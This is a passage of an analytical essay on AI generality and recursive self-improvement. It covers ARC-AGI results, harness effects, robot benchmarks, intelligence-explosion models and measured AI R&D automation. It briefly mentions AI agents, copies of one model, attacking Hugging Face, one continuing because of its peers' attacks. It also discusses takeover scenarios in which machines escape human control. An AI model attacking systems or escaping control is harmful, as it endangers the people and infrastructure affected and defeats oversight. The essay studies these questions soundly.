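Floridi assumes that engineers have to know how intelligence works before they can build it. The usual reply is that training can produce skills that nobody knows how to write down, including the unspoken knowledge that the expert systems lacked.

A language model may learn to predict text from detective novels, insurance claims and assembly instructions. Keeping track of where things are and who has moved them helps it predict all three. The model can't memorise every sentence it might meet, so an internal method for tracking objects helps more than a separate trick for each kind of document. An adjustment that improves this method improves predictions on many subjects at once, so training tends to keep it. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic, cause and effect, and guessing what another person believes.

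Predicting text doesn't directly reward finishing a long piece of work. For this developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the computer adjusts its numbers to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right nine times in ten. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

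0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

If the model rereads its work and corrects half its mistakes, each step comes out right 95% of the time, and the chance of success rises to

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

Rewarding only correct answers will therefore favour attempts that include rereading, even if no developer thought of rewarding it. Planning is favoured in a similar way, because an attempt that starts with a sensible plan is more likely to finish. If the problems come from many fields, the habits that help in all of them are reinforced most.

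This explains how training on many tasks could produce something more general than a collection of separate skills, but it doesn't guarantee that result. Training keeps whatever scores well, so if a shortcut scores as well as a general method, training may produce either. The general method has an advantage only when the problems are varied enough that shortcuts fail.

### Skill and the ability to learn

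Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that the result is general intelligence, because broad training may produce broad skill without the ability to learn new things. A tourist with a thick phrasebook can manage in many situations without being able to learn a language that has no phrasebook.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, makes this argument in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that could learn every human skill as efficiently as people do. By this definition, a machine could do every job in the economy and still not be AGI if it needed a million practice runs to learn each job and a person needed only ten.

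The foundation says that current reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can automate a field if the underlying model has been trained on enough material about it and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions. Meeting them in other fields is expensive, so the foundation expects AI to spread one field at a time, starting where the investment pays off. It concludes that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the field in a way that human reasoning does not.

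The contrast with people seems too sharp, since a person who has just learned the rules of chess also reasons badly about chess. The argument depends on people becoming competent quickly, with little practice and without anyone preparing the task for them. If machines can't do this, developers may add fields for decades without producing a system that can handle a field they never thought of. This improves on the original monkey objection because it identifies the method and the point where it stops working, and suggests an experiment. However, it may not block the path as a whole, because AI research consists partly of programming, so a system might reach step 4 without completing step 3.

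### Tests designed to be unfamiliar

The foundation's tests are an attempt at this experiment. In the original 2019 version, ARC-AGI-1, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorised knowledge is not supposed to help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. A task may require applying several rules in sequence or working out that a shape stands for something. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. More than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, to make sure that all of them could be solved.

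Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models much bigger and trained them on much more text, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely improved. Models that reasoned at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, did far better. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was slower. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, still put language models below 20% on it, although the same models scored above 90% in many categories of a well-known test of general knowledge. The survey took this as evidence that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. Newer models have scored above 20% on ARC-AGI-2.

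The foundation doubts that all of this progress came from better reasoning. Developers can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this training, the secret test puzzles are no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes that this happened with both tests, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code in the ARC puzzles.

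The foundation changed the format for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, explains that the earlier versions tested static reasoning and that the new one would also call for exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition. Each task is a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

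The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures. Players need only a sense of objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals, which is close to Mitchell's list of what infants know. To check that two games differed, they asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also ran a million random moves to confirm that nobody could pass a level beyond the first by luck.

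The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people playing the same game for the first time, so a system that tries everything until something works will do badly. Thinking doesn't count as a move, so a machine may reason for as long as its owner will pay. Human testers could solve every game. The best AI model at the March 2026 launch scored 0.50%, according to a later rescoring.

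### From 0.50% to 62.7%

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different results, one from each of two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves and determines what it can remember between turns. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record of a long game so that earlier work stays available.

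| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the fair measure of improvement since March. Comparing the March score with 99.9% would mix a change of model with a change in how much the model can remember, which has a large effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled the scores of its earlier model GPT-5.6. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on.

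*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with Astra's score, but the harness added only the last 37 points to the 62 that came from the model. It is also unclear that the extra memory is cheating. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so a harness that discards the model's earlier thinking handicaps it. The higher score may be the better guide to what Astra can do, even though it is useless for measuring change since March.

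According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Working out rules from a few observations and using them on a harder level is close to the abstraction and transfer that Mitchell said nobody knew how to build.

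OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation disagrees. It thinks a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Developers also had six months to study the public games, and could have trained their models on thousands of invented ones, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier tests. If they did, the score would partly reflect how fast a company can prepare a model for a known kind of problem. No evidence here shows that OpenAI did this, but models failed the test on the day it came out, which is when a test of learning from scratch is most informative.

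After eleven weeks, OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the new model was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users were complaining of failures. The 100% is comparable to the 62.7% only if it came from the Standard harness. Even if it didn't, ARC-AGI-3 has little left to measure on at least one setup.

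### Laundry

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment that tests Mitchell's suspicion about bodies. The testing company Artificial Analysis published the experiment on 25 November. Nine language models each wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, while a separate program kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and then faced scenes with a different layout and lighting.

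GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, which includes credit for partly finished work. It played a toy piano and used an abacus, and all nine models steered perfectly around a warehouse. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. The models persistently struggled to grasp objects, and whenever they succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, they did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish even though they had information that it was fragile.

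This looks like the pattern Marcus described, in which machines fail at what people find easy. GPT-5.6 Sol was another example. OpenAI says the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics while it was doing badly at ARC-AGI-3's little puzzle games. It is less clear whether the robot results support Mitchell's deeper claim. If thinking required a body, we would expect systems without bodies to be poor at abstract thought, but they are much better at mathematics than at physical tasks such as laundry.

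Some of the difficulty may also lie outside the model. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the group Robocurve kept the same model, GPT-6 Astra, but gave it better control software, and its success at standing three bottles upright rose from five attempts in ten to all ten. Astra, the older model, scored 46.1 on the humanoid test, and its successor scored 25 points higher on the same tasks within a few months.

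Another weakness is unreliability. On a test using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. It failed at least once on the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes a test of how well models recall facts without making them up, on which the best model scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. Neither result by itself is evidence against generality, since people also forget things and make mistakes, and neither report gives a human score for comparison. But a long project offers many chances to go wrong, as the ten-step example suggests, and a system that errs often will need people to check its work.

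### How much of the objection survives

Mitchell's claim that nobody knew how to give machines an infant's grasp of objects and causes, or the ability to build abstractions on it, was reasonable in 2021. It is now hard to defend for grid-based games played with a few keys, though it still has force for robots that handle physical objects. Anyone who makes the objection today should say which abilities are missing and how a test would detect them, and should expect to revise that list.

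Floridi's claim about method is now much weaker for a different reason. Engineers have built systems that learn new games, even though they still have no agreed theory of intelligence. Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who in 1977 compared AI to medieval alchemy: people pour substances together to see what happens, and the results may one day supply the data for a science. The comparison supports both sides. Alchemists made many real discoveries without understanding them, but they never turned lead into gold, because nothing they could do to lead in a furnace would have worked.

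The objection about preparation holds up better. Every high score described here comes from a field that developers knew about in advance, or at least had months to study. A stronger test would use a new kind of problem every time and record only the first attempt. The foundation describes the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target and builds a new version of its test when models catch up with the old one. The laundry example suggests that there are still tasks that untrained people do easily and new models fail on the first attempt. If the foundation eventually can't find any, the claim that broad training produces only broad skill will be very difficult to defend.

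We can't learn much from any of these tests about minds far beyond the human level. The maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 is 100%, which a person could in principle reach. Floridi uses a joke from The Economist to warn against extending a rising line past the end of the data. American turkeys weighed 13.2 pounds on average in 1929 and more than 30 by the time of the joke, so at this rate they will outgrow the planet within 6,000 years. Growth that looks exponential is often the early part of an S-shaped curve that flattens. However, Good's argument depends on machines that deliberately improve their own successors, which turkeys don't do.

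## Why would machines that improve AI become far more intelligent than people?

Good went from a machine that designs better machines to an intelligence explosion in one sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the step a long article. Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

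1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers expects AI within centuries, and each later stage within decades of the one before, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents this.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers thinks they will probably use an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible. It reliably produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may have the same drawback, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning look extendible to him. Today's training methods have no obvious feature that would stop them at the human level, although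 a method could pass that level and reach its limit soon afterwards.

Premise 3 depends almost entirely on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers uses to support it. The thesis holds that a given percentage increase in intelligence brings at least the same percentage increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 generations, the newest machine is about a thousand times as intelligent as the people who built the first, if such a number means anything. But if the gains halve with each generation, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those people, and Good gave no reason to rule this out.

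The thesis also doesn't specify how fast intelligence would grow. Seventy-three generations take 73 years at one a year, but less than a year and a half at one a week. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that intelligence can't reach infinity by a particular date unless the generation time, the time for one trip round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If every generation needs a six-month training run, intelligence can grow very fast but stays finite on any given date, however large the improvements become.

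### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book replaces the chain of generations with a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the machine's intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance stays constant and the machine's own effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially, though this growth may be fast or slow.

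Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supposes that a constant amount of human effort has been doubling the system's ability every 18 months. The same effort therefore raises ability by a constant percentage, which is a larger gain when the system is more able, so each further unit of ability takes less effort. In this model recalcitrance is 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence.

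Now let the machine reach the point where it contributes as much design effort as its developers do. Set *I* = 1 at that moment and keep the developers' effort at 1, so that total effort is 1 + *I*. Dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/*I* gives

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × (1 + *I*) × *I*

The constant *k* is ln 2 ÷ 18 per month, which matches the earlier doubling time. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and reaches 3.8 times its starting level after a year, about 25 times after 17 months, and a thousand times after about 17.97 months. It grows without limit as month 18 approaches.

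Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real machine could be infinitely intelligent, so the equation has to stop being true before month 18. It matters how long before, because most of the growth comes in the last few weeks.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such assumptions need far more support than anyone has given them. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people.

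Even exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at a growth rate of 2% a year. It would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Fast growth also often ends. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

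Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and another is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. The other three are about research, physics and the measurement of intelligence.

Research gets harder over time, he says, because the easiest discoveries are made first. In the 1950s the American drug regulator approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware about every two years, the pattern known as Moore's law, but they needed far more people and money to do it, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971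 and 2014.

Thorstad partly accepts the reply that machines would be better researchers than people, since productivity falls partly because researchers must master everything found out before them, and machines are good at that. But he thinks easy discoveries become scarce, whoever is looking for them.

The physical limits are easiest to see in chips. Packing more transistors into the same area means putting more energy through it, which overheats the circuit. New factories cost billions. The transistors in the best circuits that Thorstad describes are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He expects any way of improving AI to meet such limits eventually. That seems right, but machines might already be far more capable than people by then. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking is physically possible on very little power, and nobody has shown that the limit for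 machines is close to the human level.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence would grow as fast as computing power. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in performance. He adds that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would accept.

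These examples depend on the choice of scale, though. In chess, a fixed gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by a fixed amount. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and 800 points to about a hundred to one. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against an opponent of fixed strength rise exponentially. Thorstad is right that 33 million is an absurd figure for the growth of machine intelligence, but calling the growth linear also requires choosing a scale, and there is no established scale for general intelligence.

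### Alan Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with an example. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, differed relatively little from an average person, yet he designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad finds two faults with this example.

It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still to be made. Sceptics accept that returns can be high at first but deny that they stay high through many rounds of self-improvement, and one early case can't settle whether they do.

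The example also treats intelligence and the ability to design computers as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers says his argument would work equally well with some other capacity in place of intelligence, so he could restate the example in terms of design ability alone. Thorstad answers that Turing's machines had no obvious design ability, and that the gap between Turing's design ability and the average person's may have been enormous.

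A defender can avoid the confusion by talking from the start about skill at AI research, since that is the skill that helps build better AI. The objection to relying on one early case is harder to answer, and answering it requires data from a longer period.

Bostrom offers more detail than Chalmers, and Thorstad sorts it into three classes. One class contains plausible improvements that Thorstad thinks Bostrom reads too much into. If the first human-level AI were a copy of a brain, programmers could probably speed it up quickly by simplifying it, but Bostrom concedes that such improvements might soon bring diminishing returns. An AI could also read the entire Library of Congress, but Thorstad points out that humanity already has the library and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. The third improvement in this class is running the AI on more or faster hardware.

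Thorstad thinks other suggestions from Bostrom just restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen. One is that a programmer might be a single insight away from superintelligence. Another is that AI might become good enough at general reasoning to apply it to itself. Thorstad accepts that both are possible but says Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

The third class is misread history, which matters most because it is the source of the falling recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation. Bostrom says a doubling every 18 months roughly matches Moore's law combined with advances in software, and he assumes that the effort behind it was roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, and that hardware capacity isn't intelligence anyway. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising and that of intelligence must have risen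 even more.

The effort clearly rose, but it doesn't follow that recalcitrance rose in Bostrom's sense, which is effort divided by the number of units gained. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times, so the yearly gain was also about three million times as large at the end as at the start. Chipmakers achieved that larger gain with 18 times the effort. Each doubling therefore took more research than in 1971, but each additional transistor took well over 100,000 times less.

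Thorstad's conclusion still holds if intelligence rises by one unit each time the number of transistors doubles. In that case, a unit of intelligence took 18 times as much effort at the end of the period as at the start, so recalcitrance rose. The same history of chipmaking can therefore support Bostrom or Thorstad, depending on how we convert transistors into intelligence.

### Rising recalcitrance

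The data scientist Sebastian Benthall had already complained that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses the equation anyway to show how much depends on recalcitrance. He lets both quantities rise in a straight line with intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = (*a* × *I* + *b*) ÷ (*c* × *I* + *d*)

When *I* is large, *b* and *d* hardly matter, and the rate settles at *a*/*c*. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each year rather than exploding, even though the machine puts more and more effort into improving itself.

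Benthall tries to show that recalcitrance would rise by looking at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models the machine as an ideal statistical reasoner that starts with certain expectations and updates them as data arrive. It could make its calculations more accurate, but only until they are exact. It could find a faster algorithm, but the hardware limits its speed. It can't intelligently improve its starting expectations without data, because they are by definition whatever it didn't learn from data. To get better data, it has to deal with the outside world, and how difficult that is depends on the environment.

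Benthall infers that a machine can't become much more intelligent by rewriting its own code alone. This works as an objection to the idea of a program improving itself without new hardware or data, but it applies much less to an AI company, which constantly buys chips and collects data. Benthall's limits also apply to a perfect reasoner, and he doesn't estimate how far below them people are.

### Comparing harder research with better researchers

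Resolving the dispute requires a measurable quantity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on reinvested intelligence, so that it could be tested against historical observations. Much of the recent discussion uses one number, the returns to research, or *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research put into it doubles.

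Software quality here means how much a given set of computers can do. Software that is twice as good runs the same AI on half the computing power. If AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed, doubling software quality lets twice as many AI researchers run at once. Research effort is therefore proportional to software quality, at least at first.

Suppose *r* is 1.5. To double the quality of the software, the researchers have to multiply the total research done so far by 2<sup>1/1.5</sup>, or about 1.59. Each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much new research as the one before, because the easy discoveries are gone. But there are now twice as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 0.79, times as long as the last. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes nine and a half and the third about seven and a half.

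With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers aren't enough to keep up, and it takes about 1.35 times as long. In general,

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2<sup>(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

When *r* is 1, research gets harder as fast as the number of researchers grows, and growth is exponential. Bostrom's and Benthall's models can also be compared by their values of *r* if we treat software quality as intelligence. The table shows how long ten doublings of software quality take if the first takes one year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

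| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 (Benthall's rising recalcitrance) | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| *r* = 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 years |
| *r* = 1 (constant recalcitrance) | the same | 10 years |
| *r* = 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 years |
| *r* without limit (Bostrom's falling recalcitrance) | 0.5 times | 2 years |

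When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. For *r* = 1.5, that time is about four years and ten months. The formula then gives infinite software quality, which is impossible, so something the formula leaves out must slow progress before that point.

Ideas get harder to find in every row except the last, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. This is true even when *r* is 1.5 and growth is explosive, so his evidence on drugs, crops and chips rules out an explosion only if research productivity falls fast enough. Chip capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times while research effort doubled only about four times. If the total amount of research grew in step with the yearly effort, *r* for chips was about 5, far above 1, even though Thorstad uses them as an example of declining productivity. Chips need factories as well as ideas, and we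 can't infer *r* for AI software from their history.

### Estimating the returns

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought reply to Thorstad and other recent sceptics. About half of the paper is empirical. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the evidence makes strong growth in machine learning plausible, and they model the conditions under which it would occur. They draw some of their figures from a survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

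Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises that survey, which estimates returns to research in several kinds of software, including computer chess. Good data are rare because researchers need a long record of how much computing a program took to do the same job, and a record of how much research went into it. For most kinds of software, nobody has kept the computing record.

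The estimates are also easy to misread. A draft of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper put *r* at 1.51 for linear programming, a standard method for problems such as scheduling deliveries. A reader who checked the survey's table found a middle value of 1.077. He also noticed that the draft gave a 90% range as 0.082 to 2.42, when the lower end should have been 0.82. Kirk-Giannini accepted the correction to the range. He explained that he had meant to use the survey's simpler, "naive" estimates throughout, but that another figure in the draft, 1.58, came from the survey's more complex statistical model. The naive estimate for that figure was 1.66.

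These corrections greatly change the forecast. If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings take about four and a half years when *r* is 1.51 and about eight when it is 1.077. Across the corrected range of *r*, they take from three to 22 years. That range of *r* includes 1, so we can't tell from it whether the doublings would speed up or slow down.

Linear programming and chess also may not resemble AI research. In addition, AI companies have increased their staff and their computers at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Suppose software becomes four times as good in a year in which the research staff grows 1.6 times and the computers available for experiments grow fourfold. If the extra staff caused all of the improvement, *r* is about 2.9. If doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling the computers, *r* for staff alone is about 0.75. The worked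 example holds the hardware fixed, so it needs the value for researchers alone, which is hard to estimate from a period when both grew.

### Copies of one researcher

The worked example also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* calls this a big assumption because a second human scientist brings different training and ideas, while a second copy of a model is identical to the first. He says a firm staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, and asks whether running ChatGPT five times would produce research ideas five times as good. He also notes that a model needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy.

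Kirk-Giannini replies that the copies would divide up many tasks rather than all work on one question. He imagines Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory, and a machine that can duplicate her. The duplicates would start with the same background, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers can. Hiring has its own drawback, because a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool of talent has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. He concludes that doubling the copies would roughly double the research.

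The commenter accepts this for a few Avas but expects diminishing returns as their number grows. He thinks science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, which a crowd of Avas would lack. The attack on Hugging Face gives his worry some support, because nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model, and one of them treated its peers' attacks as a reason to continue.

The model can represent this disagreement by having research effort grow as software quality to the power γ (gamma), where γ = 1 means that twice as many copies do twice as much work. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2<sup>(1/*r* − γ)</sup> times as long as the last. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use γ = 1 as their default. If γ is 0.5, four times as many copies do only twice as much work, and each doubling takes about 12% longer than the one before even when *r* is 1.5. With that *r*, growth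 accelerates only if γ is above two thirds. With an *r* of 1.077, γ has to be above 0.93, so even a small loss of work to shared blind spots could keep growth from accelerating.

Neither side has measured γ. Estimates of *r* from the past already include some duplicated work, because people also duplicate more work as their teams grow. So γ should count only how much more work the copies duplicate than people do. A laboratory could measure this directly by giving the same research problem to ten copies and then to a hundred.

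### How long the growth has to last

The value of *r* may also change over time. Suppose it is 1.5 for the first five doublings, then drops to 0.7 because the best ideas have run out. The sixth doubling takes about ten and a half months instead of less than four, and ten doublings take 12 years instead of 4.4. Thorstad would be right that the growth wasn't sustained, but the software would already have become 32 times as good in the first 40 months.

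Software can improve quickly even if *r* is below 1 from the start, because *r* determines only how long each doubling takes compared with the last. If a sudden supply of AI researchers cut the first doubling to one month and *r* were 0.7, software would be 32 times as good in under ten months, even though each doubling would take longer than the one before.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Thorstad's objections apply most to the strong version, in which growth continues until machines are many times as intelligent as people. The weak version requires much less, and they argue that it has better arguments behind it, faces less compelling objections, and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement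 could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities in January has a problem if the model's successor is far more capable by June, even if growth then stops.

Thorstad thinks arguments for catastrophe become harder to make once they give up the strong version. Slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to respond, so a single AI is less likely to take control of everything. Less powerful machines would have to rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money and influence, and proponents would have to show how those could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. A burst of growth that ends early can still be dangerous, but how dangerous depends on how capable the machines are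 by then.

The worked example doesn't show whether machines would become far more intelligent than people, because it measures software quality by the computing saved. Software a thousand times as good could run a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability, or one much larger model. Thorstad notes that the errors of AI models fall with additional computing according to a power law, so each further reduction takes much more computing than the last. If intelligence rises by one step for each doubling of computing, ten doublings give ten steps. We can work out from the value of *r* how soon those steps would come, but not whether ten are enough to get from a human researcher to a machine that people can no longer control.

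## What does AI's present share of AI research show about self-improvement?

The growth models assume that machines do a large part of AI research. AI companies have started to publish figures on the share of their own research that machines already do, and these figures provide some evidence about steps 4 and 5 of the path.

The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (November 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the complete version, in which AI develops more capable AI without human intervention. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have achieved this. Their figures measure automation and mostly come from their own records, which outsiders can't easily check.

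### Who writes the code

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that number includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code.

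The share of code that AI writes can overstate its share of the work. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what a program should do, have Claude write it in five minutes, and spend the afternoon checking it. Claude has then written all of the code but saved her perhaps a few hours of typing. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement, reports a similar gap at Google, where AI writes over 75% of production code but only 11.9% of pull requests, the bundles of changes that engineers submit for review, involve little human interaction.

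In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it ignores the quality of the code.

### Research tasks with a score

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

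This is strong evidence that the models got better at a real part of AI research, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The company warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Real training code presumably leaves much less, because engineers have already worked on it.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to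 models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

Epoch AI's test InnovationEval produced a much weaker result. Owen and Bye (2026) answer the question in their title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In the test, agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

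Part of the difference between 97% and 15% comes from the standard of comparison. Anthropic compared its agents with two people working for a week, while Epoch AI compared agents with an idea that had already succeeded. Most research ideas fail, so a human researcher given the same problem might not have matched the paper either. But AI research needs some ideas that succeed, so InnovationEval is the better guide to whether agents could advance the field by themselves, although it has tested them against only one technique so far.

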